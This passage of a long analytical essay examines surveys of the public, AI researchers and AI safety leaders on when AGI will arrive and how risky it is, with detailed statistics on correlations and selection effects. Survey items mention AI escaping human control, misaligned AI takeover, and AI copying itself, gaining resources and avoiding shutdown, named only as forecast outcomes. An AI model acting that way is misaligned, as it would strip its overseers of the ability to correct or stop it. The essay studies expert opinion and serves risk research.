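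This result may not extend to worry about catastrophe. People can easily infer that employers will need fewer workers if AI does most people's work. Expecting capable AI to cause human extinction requires further beliefs, for example about whether developers can control their systems, and people who build AI may differ from the public on those questions. A forecast of higher unemployment also doesn't measure worry, since somebody might welcome a future with less work. But the result does show that ordinary respondents can connect a forecast of AI progress by a given year with a forecast of its effects, which makes it a little more plausible that they would do so for catastrophe.

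### More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence than human-level AI

In Sweden, people's answers about powerful AI and its dangers were less consistent with each other. Fors Connolly and colleagues invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take a survey between June and October 2024, first online and then on paper, and about a quarter responded. They asked whether AI would lead to each of six possible developments and, if so, when.

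More people thought AI would lead to superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control (33.9%) than thought it would lead to computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans (28.4%). This could not happen if everyone who expected uncontrollable superintelligence also expected AI to match humans at every job first. At least 5.5% of the sample, or about one in six of those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, thought AI would never do every job as well as a human. The true share could be much higher, because the totals don't show how many people said yes to both.

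Adding up the timing answers shows where the mismatch comes from.

| Expected within | AI that does all jobs as well as humans | Uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 years | 13.1% | 9.5% |
| 15 years | 19.8% | 17.1% |
| 20 years | 22.9% | 23.2% |
| Ever | 28.4% | 33.9% |

Up to 15 years ahead, more people expected human-level AI than superintelligence, as we would expect if people had a single model of AI progress in mind. At 20 years the shares were almost equal. Nearly all of the final gap comes from people who chose "more than 20 years" (10.8% for superintelligence and 5.4% for human-level AI). This suggests that many people who expected machines to escape human control someday had no particular path of AI development in mind. The idea is common in films and novels, and people can believe it will happen eventually without having a view on whether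 robots will ever match humans at jobs such as plumbing.

Another possible explanation is that these people's answers were consistent, given how the question was worded. "All types of jobs" includes nursing, childcare, hairdressing and the priesthood. A machine could outwit people at strategy, persuasion and hacking, and so escape their control, without being able to do all of these jobs. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that their question resembles the one about full automation of every occupation in Grace and colleagues' survey, which produced a much later date than the one about tasks. They think their wording may have made respondents more sceptical. If they had asked about AI that can do most office work or scientific research, more than 33.9% might well have expected it.

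The yes-or-no format could also have contributed. Someone who thought uncontrollable superintelligence had a 30% chance of happening had to choose between "will lead to" and "will not lead to". Some such people may have chosen "will" to express concern, which they would have had less reason to do when asked about robots doing jobs. If some did, the 33.9% partly reflects worry as well as belief.

If people have no single model of AI progress, expecting AGI sooner or later might not affect their fear of losing control, because they do not think of one as leading to the other. If they simply took "all types of jobs" literally, the survey used a poor measure of AGI, and their beliefs about AGI and catastrophe could still be closely connected. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but asking the same people about AGI defined by cognitive work would help.

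### Optimists, ambivalents and sceptics

Fors Connolly and colleagues also used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts respondents into groups by their pattern of yes and no answers. They left out the question about human-level AI because, unlike the others, it did not describe a clearly good or bad outcome. A model with three groups fitted the data best.

| Share of each group expecting | Optimists (46.7% of sample) | Ambivalents (42.2%) | Sceptics (11.2%) |
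|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical advances | 96% | 81% | 33% |
| Much better living standards | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Much higher unemployment | 21% | 70% | 8% |
| Serious damage to democracy | 14% | 69% | 28% |

Sixty-five percent of the ambivalents expected uncontrollable superintelligence, compared with 11% of the optimists, so about four-fifths of the people who expected it were ambivalents.

These beliefs don't seem to have depended mainly on how powerful people thought AI would become. If they had, one group should have expected large effects of every kind and another should have expected few. The sceptics fit this pattern, since they expected little from AI, good or bad, but they were a small minority. The other two groups differed mostly over whether AI's effects would be good or bad. Ambivalents expected machines to escape human control, but also expected unemployment and damage to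 democracy, which much less advanced AI could cause.

This agrees with Elsey and Moss's finding that everyday worry was more closely related to expecting harm in general than to expecting superhuman AI. One possible reason is the affect heuristic, in which a general good or bad feeling about AI shapes each judgement about it. Another is that people who distrust companies and governments expect them to handle every aspect of AI badly. In either case, people who expect AGI at the same time could still differ widely on how dangerous it is.

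### Dates among people who expect AI to arrive

The Swedish survey reports correlations between dates, calculated only among people who gave them. This avoids the problem of "never" answers but leaves out most of the sample. The highest correlation for any pair of developments, 0.70, was between the dates for human-level AI and for uncontrollable superintelligence, so people who expected human-level AI sooner also tended to expect a loss of control sooner.

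This is the most direct evidence about dates in any of these surveys, but it is not a correlation between an expected date and a risk estimate. Everyone in the calculation already thought that superintelligence would escape human control. Anyone who believes that uncontrollable superintelligence requires human-level AI first has to give it the same date as human-level AI or a later one, and that alone would produce a positive correlation. To learn whether people who expect AGI sooner are more likely to expect a catastrophe at all, researchers would have to check whether, among everyone who gave a date for human-level AI, those with earlier dates were more likely to expect uncontrollable superintelligence. Fors Connolly and colleagues do not report this comparison.

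The other correlations suggest that early dates for catastrophe partly reflect a tendency to expect everything early. All six dates were positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.37 to 0.70. People who expected medical breakthroughs soon tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence soon (0.42), and so did people who expected a rapid rise in living standards (0.53). Belief in fast AI progress would explain this, because faster progress would bring both benefits and dangers sooner. A habit of choosing early options on every question, unrelated to AI, would also explain it. Fear is a less convincing explanation, because fearful people have no obvious reason to expect medical breakthroughs sooner.

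The factors that predicted people's general attitude to AI did not predict the dates they gave well. Education was the strongest predictor of which group someone belonged to. The odds of being an optimist rather than an ambivalent were 1.69 times as high for people with higher education, but education did not correlate significantly with any of the six dates. Men were more likely than women to be ambivalents, but gender did not correlate significantly with the dates either. If expecting AI sooner were a major reason for fearing it, education and gender might be expected to correlate with both attitudes and dates.

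Age was weakly related to both expected timing and attitudes towards AI, in a direction that does not fit the idea that people who expect AGI sooner worry more. Among people who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, older respondents tended to expect it sooner (r = -0.19). In the whole sample, older people were slightly more likely to be optimists and younger people to be ambivalents, though the overall effect of age on group membership was not statistically significant.

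## AI researchers whose expected dates moved while their risk estimates stayed put

A repeated survey, unlike a single one, can test whether worry rises when expected dates move closer. The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions since 2016. Between its survey of 738 researchers in the summer of 2022 and its survey of 2,778 in October 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, but the median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level outcome did not change.

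### The questions and the answers

Grace and colleagues measured risk in two ways. They asked everyone to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, they asked more directly for the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents, chosen at random, estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause this, while others estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it.

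| Question | Answers in 2022 and 2023 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 461 and 1,714 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 461 and 1,714 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome | 559 and 2,704 | median 5%, mean 14% | median 5%, mean 9% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar | 149 and 1,321 | median 5%, mean 15.7% | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
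| Chance that inability to control AI causes it | 162 and 661 | median 10%, mean 20.5% | median 10%, mean 19.4% |

In 2023 another 655 people answered the version with a 100-year deadline. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. There is no 2022 figure to compare these with.

A change in who took part does not seem to explain the earlier dates. In 2022 Grace and colleagues invited authors from two machine learning conferences, and in 2023 they also invited authors from four more publications. In the 2023 survey, authors from the original two conferences and authors from the added publications gave 50% dates for HLMI only about three months apart.

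One measure of concern did fall between 2022 and 2023. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome dropped from 48% to 38%, which is too large a change to attribute to chance. People quitting the survey early may explain part of the drop. Only 73% of respondents finished in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023, so the 2022 figure would be too high if less worried respondents were more likely to quit. That should also have raised the 2022 answers to the direct questions about extinction, yet the averages for those questions hardly changed. However, so few people answered them in 2022 that the survey could have missed a real rise or fall of three or four percentage points.

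### How much should the estimates have risen?

The lack of movement is not necessarily surprising. Apart from the 100-year version, the questions had no deadline, so expecting AGI 13 years sooner should raise the answers only if researchers thought early AGI was more dangerous.

The two forecasters discussed earlier disagree about how much an earlier arrival raises the risk. McAleese's estimate falls by one percentage point for each year of delay, so it roughly doubles from 12% for arrival in 2060 to 25% for arrival in 2047. Lifland's rises only from 45% for arrival after 2060 to 50% for arrival between 2040 and 2060. If researchers had changed their answers in the same proportions, their 15.7% average for extinction from AI advances would have risen to about 33% on McAleese's view and about 17% on Lifland's. The data are strong evidence against a rise as large as McAleese's, but they can't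 distinguish one as small as Lifland's from no change. On Lifland's view, someone who started at 5% would move to about 5.6%, and would probably still write 5%.

This comparison doesn't account for other influences on researchers' views of the danger. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT came out, two widely publicised open letters warned about AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. The letters might have made researchers more worried, while regulation, or using chatbots that mostly followed instructions, might have reassured them. Earlier expected dates could therefore have affected risk estimates, with these other influences cancelling out the effect.

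Risk estimates may also have stayed stable because researchers did not change their minds about what would follow HLMI. In both years the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than humans at all professions in that time. A sudden acceleration is one of the main reasons to fear early AGI, so researchers who came to expect HLMI sooner, but not faster progress afterwards, had less reason to raise their risk estimates.

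### What a stable median can hide

A median can stay the same while many people change their answers. In 2023, about 58% of researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome and 38% gave at least 10%, so roughly a fifth gave an answer from 5% up to just under 10%. Many of them probably chose 5% because it is a round number. With so many answers clustered around the median, a lot of them have to cross it before it moves. Between the two surveys, the share giving 10% or more fell by ten percentage points while the median remained at 5%.

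Individual changes can also cancel out. Suppose one researcher moves her expected date for HLMI from 2060 to 2035 and raises her risk estimate from 10% to 30%, while a colleague moves his date from 2040 to 2055 and lowers his estimate from 4% to 1%. For both researchers, the earlier date goes with the higher risk estimate, but a group median of 5% would not change. Grace and colleagues surveyed a new sample each time, so they cannot tell how common such changes were.

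A stable median risk estimate also doesn't rule out a correlation between dates and risk in either year. If every researcher moved HLMI 13 years closer and kept the same risk estimate, the correlation would be the same in 2023 as in 2022, because it depends only on how far each person's answers are from the average. People who expected HLMI sooner could have been much more worried in both years because something else affected both their dates and their worry, even if bringing the date closer never raised anyone's worry.

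Tracking individual changes requires questioning the same people again. *Forecasting AI Progress* did this in 2019 with researchers who had answered AI Impacts' questions in 2016, and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. As a group, they moved their 50% date for HLMI from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant. Even if someone compared each person's change in date with their change in risk estimate, a sample of 49 would be large enough to reliably detect only a fairly strong link.

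### Opinions also changed when dates did not

The earlier surveys show the reverse pattern, with attitudes changing while expected dates stayed almost the same.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of an extremely good outcome | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 20% | 5% |
| 2019 | 2060 | 20% | 2% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 10% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 10% | 5% |

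The 2019 figures come from new respondents to *Forecasting AI Progress*, who considered a slightly easier milestone: machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

Between 2016 and 2022, the average expected date for HLMI moved by only one year, but researchers halved the chance they gave to an extremely good outcome. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 68%. Over the next year, the date moved by 13 years, but that share rose only to 70%. An earlier average date therefore does not explain why researchers became more cautious after 2016.

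### Which researchers gave higher risk estimates

Grace and colleagues do not report a correlation between individuals' dates and their risk estimates. They could calculate one, since everyone received the question about long-run outcomes and 1,714 people in the 2023 survey also gave usable dates for HLMI. The anonymised answers are public, so other researchers could calculate it too.

One comparison between groups fits the idea that earlier dates go with more worry. Researchers who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and their median answer to the direct extinction questions was 10%, compared with 5% for those who studied in Europe or North America. But on the question about long-run outcomes, the Asian and North American groups both gave a median of 5% to an extremely bad outcome, and the Asian group gave a higher chance to an extremely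 good one (15% compared with 10%). The link therefore depends on which measure of risk is used. Even a consistent difference between regions would not show that, among researchers from the same region, those with earlier dates were more worried.

People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave higher estimates, with a median of 9% on the direct extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had thought about the subject little or very little. Thinking about it may have convinced them that the danger is real, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), by Katja Grace, uses the 5% figure to argue that worried volunteers did not produce the overall median.

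Grace and colleagues also report a much larger difference, with 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject giving more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. This is probably a mistake. The two groups had 1,113 and 621 members, so at those rates about 1,000 people would have given more than 10%. But only about 1,030 of all 2,704 respondents gave 10% or more, which would leave fewer than 30 among the roughly 970 who had thought about it a moderate amount. Another table in the paper gives a median of 5% for both groups.

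More experienced respondents seem slightly less worried about risk. Among people who had worked in their field for at least 20 years, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. Time in the field had no significant effect on expected dates, but the groups compared had only 36 to 65 members each, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

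### Why all tasks come 69 years before all occupations

All these comparisons use the date for HLMI, which means machines that can do every *task*. The 50% date for machines that can do every *occupation* moved from 2164 to 2116 between 2022 and 2023, but it was still 69 years later than the HLMI date.

The gap, which was more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, is hard to explain. An occupation is a collection of tasks, or perhaps one complex task, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents were told in both questions to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

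Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon or the hardest job they could imagine automating may have made full automation seem further away. The word "occupation" may also have brought physical work to mind, or led people to think about adoption even though they were told not to.

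Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 survey data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that machines could do all tasks within 20 years, but only a 2% chance that they could do all occupations. When he combined the two questions and took the median forecast instead of the average, the 50% date was 2073. The same survey can therefore support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116.

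Answers to another question suggest that the date for tasks (HLMI) is closer to what researchers expect from their own work. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their area of AI had covered since they joined it. At that rate, the median respondent's area would reach human level in 19 years. In 2023, researchers expected HLMI in 24 years and full automation of occupations in 93.

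### How unstable dates weaken a correlation

If a person's date depends heavily on how the question is asked, it is a poor measure of what that person believes. Random error of this kind makes a real correlation look weaker. In the earlier example of five people, r was -0.71, which is -225 divided by the square root of 250 × 400. The 250 measures how much their dates differ. Suppose careless guesses and misread questions add enough random error to double it to 500. On average, errors unrelated to risk leave the -225 unchanged, because they are as likely to raise it as to lower it. But the denominator grows, so r weakens to about -0.50. If errors also double the variation in risk estimates, r weakens to about -0.36.

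The general rule is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of dates × reliability of risk estimates)

where reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them. In the example both reliabilities are one half, so the observed correlation is half the true one. A weak correlation in a survey may therefore mean that dates and worry have little to do with each other, or that the questions measured one of them badly. The rule assumes that the two errors are unrelated. If a passing gloomy mood made someone give both an earlier date and a higher risk, the error would strengthen the correlation instead.

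Question wording makes the dates less reliable when it affects some respondents more than others. The gap between tasks and occupations doesn't measure this. If everybody placed occupations exactly 69 years after tasks, the order of respondents would be the same on both questions, and so would the correlation with risk. Adamczewski's results suggest that the wording does affect some people more than others. For 2080 and 2100, forecasts for all occupations formed one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, while forecasts for all tasks did not split.

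Question format causes a similar problem. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, format was the only significant predictor of respondents' dates in a statistical model that also included their backgrounds and other features of the survey. Predicted times to those dates were 57% shorter in the fixed-probabilities group than in the fixed-years group. Pooling the two groups would add this difference to the variation in dates, even though it doesn't reflect who expects AGI sooner. Calculating r separately within each format avoids this.

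A few extreme answers would outweigh all the others in a correlation based on the raw numbers, which is another reason to use ranks. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, so the average answer for the number of years until a 50% chance of automating all occupations was about 784,000, while the median was 70.

Risk estimates are unreliable too. People asked about extinction from losing control of advanced AI gave a median probability of 10%, while people asked about extinction from AI advances in general gave 5%. The first probability cannot be higher than the second, because loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Since each respondent saw only one version of the question, pooling the answers would add more variation unrelated to beliefs about dates.

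### The missing 2024 results

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon", but in mid-April 2026 that announcement was still the newest post on AI Impacts' blog, so it is unknown whether researchers' risk estimates stayed put after 2023. The 2024 answers could be a useful second test if researchers' expected dates kept moving, as they did on Metaculus, where the median date for the first general AI system went from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. A small rise in risk estimates would also be easier to detect if more people answered the direct extinction questions than in 2022, when 149 answered one and 162 answered the other.

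## AI safety leaders in 2026

A February 2026 survey provides a correlation between individuals' expected dates for AGI and their risk estimates, which the published results for the public and for AI researchers lack. Among 59 people who lead or influence work on AI safety, the correlation (r) was -0.25, so those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates. The correlation is weak, the group is small, and the way people come to join such a group can affect the correlation.

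### Who answered, and what the questions meant

The respondents attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field of existential risk, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). For the 2023 summit, a committee of eight advisers picked some of the guests and about 25 other people recommended less well-known contacts, according to CEA's announcement, *Summit on Existential Security 2023*. The organisers expected about 160 people that year. If the 2026 summit was a similar size, the results leave out roughly 100 attendees, because they cover only those who answered and agreed to share their answers publicly. The organisers acknowledge that this adds a further bias.

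The survey defined AGI as one or more AI systems that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI and could also give the year for a 25% chance. They also estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100".

| | Year with a 50% chance of AGI | Year with a 25% chance of AGI | Risk before 2100 |
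|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2033 | 2030 | 25% |
| Mean | 2034 | 2030 | 34% |
| Middle half of answers | 2031–2036 | 2028–2031 | 14–50% |
| Full range | 2027–2045 | 2026–2040 | 5–95% |

These leaders agreed much more about when AGI would arrive than about the risk of AI catastrophe. Nearly three-quarters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. Their risk estimates covered almost the whole scale, with the largest group between 20% and 29% and nine people at 70% or more.

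Some of the disagreement about risk came from the wording of the question. It did not mention AI, so someone who expected AGI late but feared nuclear war could still give a high estimate. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if present-day humans were gone. Another put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

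The definition of AGI caused a similar problem, because more than 10% of jobs involve physical work. One respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier if the definition had covered only computer jobs. That is a large difference, since half of all the dates fall within five years of each other. Differences in interpretation like these usually make a correlation look weaker than it is.

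### What a correlation of -0.25 means

Squaring r (0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625) shows that a straight-line relationship with dates accounts for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. The remaining 94% has to do with other factors, including the differences in interpretation.

A correlation from 59 people could also be partly luck. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true correlation in 95% of repeated random samples. Because r cannot go beyond -1 or 1, its errors are lopsided, so statisticians first convert it to a scale where the errors are roughly symmetrical. If all 59 people answered both questions, the calculation is as follows.

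1. Convert r to the new scale, where ln is the natural logarithm: z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ × ln(0.75 / 1.25) = -0.255.
2. Find the standard error, the typical size of a chance error on that scale: 1 / √(59 − 3) = 0.134.
3. Multiply it by 1.96 to get the margin for 95% confidence, 0.262. The interval for z runs from -0.517 to 0.007.
4. Convert both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1). The interval for r runs from about -0.48 to 0.01.

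The interval only just includes zero. If there were no link, a random sample of this size would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in 18, so the result narrowly misses the usual one-in-20 threshold for statistical significance. That is not good evidence that there is no link, because a survey of 59 people would miss a true correlation of -0.25 about half the time. Detecting a correlation of that size four times out of five, the usual standard, would take roughly 120 people.

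The calculation treats the 59 people as a random sample from a larger group, which they weren't, and it works best when neither set of answers has a long tail. The risk estimates had one, and one person with unusual answers could matter. If the person who gave the latest date, 2045, also gave the lowest risk, 5%, that pair of answers would supply more than a fifth of the sum used to calculate the correlation. Correlating the ranks of the answers instead would show how much the result depends on such people.

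A weak correlation can still go with a sizeable difference in risk estimates. The slope of the best-fitting line is r times the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the risk estimates, divided by the standard deviation of the dates. The standard deviation was 24.2 percentage points for the risk estimates and probably about four years for the dates, judging by the dates' middle half and full range. The slope is then 0.25 × 24.2 / 4, or about 1.5 points per year. On average, people who expected AGI in 2031 would give a risk estimate about 7.5 points higher than people who expected it in 2036.

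That is steeper than McAleese's one point per year, and much steeper than Lifland's estimates. But the interval for r is consistent with slopes from about three points per year to zero, so the survey can't show whose estimates are closer to these leaders' views. The survey also compares different people, who may disagree about much besides the date. The 2100 deadline probably explains little of the slope, because even the latest 50% date is 2045.

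### Where they wanted more resources

Early and late forecasters differed most clearly on priorities. Respondents rated whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to several problems, from -2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-assisted human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average, at +0.78. Work on "better futures", which aims to make the long-term future good as well as survivable, averaged +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged -0.14.

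Respondents who expected a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 or earlier leaned towards giving more resources to work on AI misalignment. Those with later dates leaned substantially towards giving it fewer, and they account for almost all of the overall average's lean in that direction. The organisers describe this gap as more pronounced than the link between respondents' dates and their risk estimates.

The question was about extra resources, so the answers don't show whether respondents who expected AGI sooner were more afraid of AI escaping human control, though they may have been. Someone can greatly fear misaligned AI but think other dangers are more neglected. One respondent said their answers focused mainly on which problems seemed most neglected. A person who expects AGI in 2040 may also see less need to move resources now because they believe the field will grow anyway before then.

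Jan, a commenter on the published results, pointed out that the question was unclear. Some people may have imagined a growing budget and asked for more of everything, while others assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one problem means less for another. This could explain why the average for misaligned AI was slightly negative in a group so worried about catastrophe. It doesn't obviously explain why early and late forecasters differed, unless one group was more likely to imagine a fixed budget.

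Respondents could also choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. So even if early forecasters wanted more work on misaligned AI, they did not necessarily want more technical research.

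### How selection changes the correlation

One commenter on the summit pointed out that people who think AGI is a century away, or that it will be safe, seldom spend their careers trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. The commenter added that people who worry about present-day AI but do not expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. The survey therefore leaves out many of the people whose views would best test the link between AGI timelines and worry about catastrophe.

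Leaving them out narrows the range of dates, which usually weakens a correlation. If the total variation in the leaders' risk estimates is 100 units, dates account for 6.25 of them and everything else for 93.75. Suppose a wider group had dates twice as spread out, but each year still went with the same change in risk. Because variation depends on squared differences, the part associated with dates would be four times as large, or 25 units, and the total would rise to 118.75. Dates would then account for 21% of the variation, and r would be -0.46 instead of -0.25.

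Timelines in the wider field may be more spread out than those at the summit. Another commenter noted that in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the middle half of researchers' dates for full automation ran from around 2045 to some time after 2120. Part of the difference comes from the definition, since automating all work is harder than automating 90% of roles, but the commenter thought most of it came from surveying different people. The straight line cannot continue across such a range, because at 1.5 points per year the average risk estimate would reach zero for people who expect AGI in about 2057. A correlation for the whole field therefore can't be worked out from the summit's figures alone.

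The same commenter had first compared the summit's dates with two individual forecasts. Kokotajlo's 80% range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. Someone replied that each of these ranges describes one person's uncertainty, while the survey's range describes disagreement between people's 50% dates. Only the disagreement affects r. If everyone gave the same 50% date, r could not be calculated, however unsure each person was.

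Selection can do more than weaken a correlation. Suppose that among 100 people who work in AI, those who expect AGI soon are somewhat more likely to give a high risk estimate.

| | Expect AGI soon | Expect AGI late |
|---|---|---|
| High risk estimate | 30 | 20 |
| Low risk estimate | 20 | 30 |

Among people who expect AGI soon, 60% give a high estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe, compared with 40% of the others. If we treat the two dates and the two risk levels as numbers, the correlation between years until AGI and risk is -0.2.

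Now suppose that either belief is enough to bring a person into AI safety. Some join because AGI seems close and they want to influence it, and others because it seems very dangerous, whenever it comes. The 30 people who expect AGI late and consider the risk low don't join. Among the remaining 70, 60% of those who expect AGI soon give a high risk estimate, compared with 100% of those who expect it late, because the danger was their only reason to join. The correlation is now +0.4. Anyone who surveyed only these 70 would conclude that people who expect AGI sooner worry less.

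In practice, some of the 30 would join anyway, perhaps because a friend recruited them. If 13 did, about 60% of both groups would give high estimates and the link would disappear. If joining required both an early date and a high risk estimate, only the 30 people in the top left of the table would remain, and no correlation could be measured because they would all be in the same category.

The summit's figures look more like the result of a narrowed range of dates than of selection purely for people who either expect AGI soon or worry a lot about it. No attendee gave a date after 2045 for a 50% chance of AGI, so even people who consider distant AGI very dangerous were missing, while some attendees put the risk as low as 5%. But such selection could still operate within that range, if people with dates around 2040 came only when they were especially worried. Then the link among everyone working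 on AI would be stronger than the correlation of -0.25 suggests.

Other studies of safety specialists have the same problem. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews, warns that everyone approached at least partly accepted that AI is an existential risk. It also included no one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential safety organisation that many of the interviewees criticised. An earlier survey, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, was sent to MIRI's research team in 2021, but only 44 of about 117 people invited replied, and their views on risk may have affected who did.

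### Whose views the summit represented

Jan mainly objected that the organisers had chosen people who already shared a set of ideas, which he associated with effective altruism and with two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The organisers had also recommended memos by prominent members of this circle, some arguing for more work on human takeover, before polling attendees on whether more was needed. Jan thought the results mostly amplified existing voices.

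OllieRodriguez, who ran the survey, accepted that there was a selection effect, as one would expect at an event about existential risk. He agreed that some people had answered after reading the memos and the agenda, but thought many had probably answered before. Soon after the memo platform opened, attendees' votes decided which memos appeared most prominently, and some of the organisers' original picks did less well. He thought the influence was real but smaller than Jan suggested. It is also a bigger problem for the resource results than for the correlation, since there is no obvious reason why a memo about authoritarian takeover would make people who expect AGI sooner give higher risk estimates than people who expect it later.

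A third participant in the discussion named five groups that the summit might have missed: people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers, people who study the social and political side of AI safety, and people around Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were "decently" represented. The mix of groups could affect the correlation, because each may have its own typical combination of AGI date and risk estimate. More campaigners with early dates and high risk estimates would probably have strengthened it, while more Anthropic staff who expect AGI just as soon but are hopeful about making it safe would have weakened it.

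## Experts who differ on danger more than on dates

At the summit, the correlation between expected AGI dates and risk estimates was only -0.25, so most of the disagreement about risk was unrelated to dates. Two studies looked more directly at why some experts worry and others don't. In the first, researchers had two small groups of forecasters argue for eight weeks. In the second, a researcher surveyed 111 AI experts about common objections to worrying about AI.

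### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, who had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in a forecasting tournament the year before, and 11 concerned participants, whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with proven records of predicting world events, and two were specialists. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

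The sceptics read essays on why AI might be dangerous. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group would have.

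The groups still barely converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited policymakers' and the public's response to AI. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which billions of people live under permanent AI control.

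The organisers chose people for their views on risk, so the gap in risk estimates was expected. But the project can show whether people with opposite views on risk also have opposite views on dates.

### Powerful AI by 2100

The sceptics and the concerned participants gave almost the same probability that "powerful AI" would exist by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88% respectively. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which is close to AGI.

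If an AI catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing each group's final risk estimate by its estimated chance of powerful AI gives the risk if such AI arrives. This is about 23% for the concerned group (20 / 88) and 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12 / 90). These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions. But swapping the two groups' estimated chances of powerful AI would change each group's risk estimate by less than half a percentage point.

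However, such a distant deadline can hide differences in expected dates, and the sceptics probably did expect powerful AI later. Most of them were superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, a group that gave AGI about a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and roughly 75% by 2100 (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

Forecasts for nearer dates show where the two sides of the 2023 project differed.

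| Event | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes a coding milestone by 2030 | 70% | 65% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems by 2030 | 20% | 10% |
| A robot assembles a complex model car by 2030 | 5% | 20% |
| AI writes and releases better AI software, unasked, by 2030 | 2% | 10% |
| Evaluators find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% |
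| World economy grows by more than 15% in one year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |

The sceptics expected at least as much progress as the concerned group in coding and mathematics. They expected much less in robotics, and the gap was widest for AI that acts on its own and AI that transforms the economy. The sceptics' highest forecast for economic growth (11.2%) was below the concerned group's lowest (15%).

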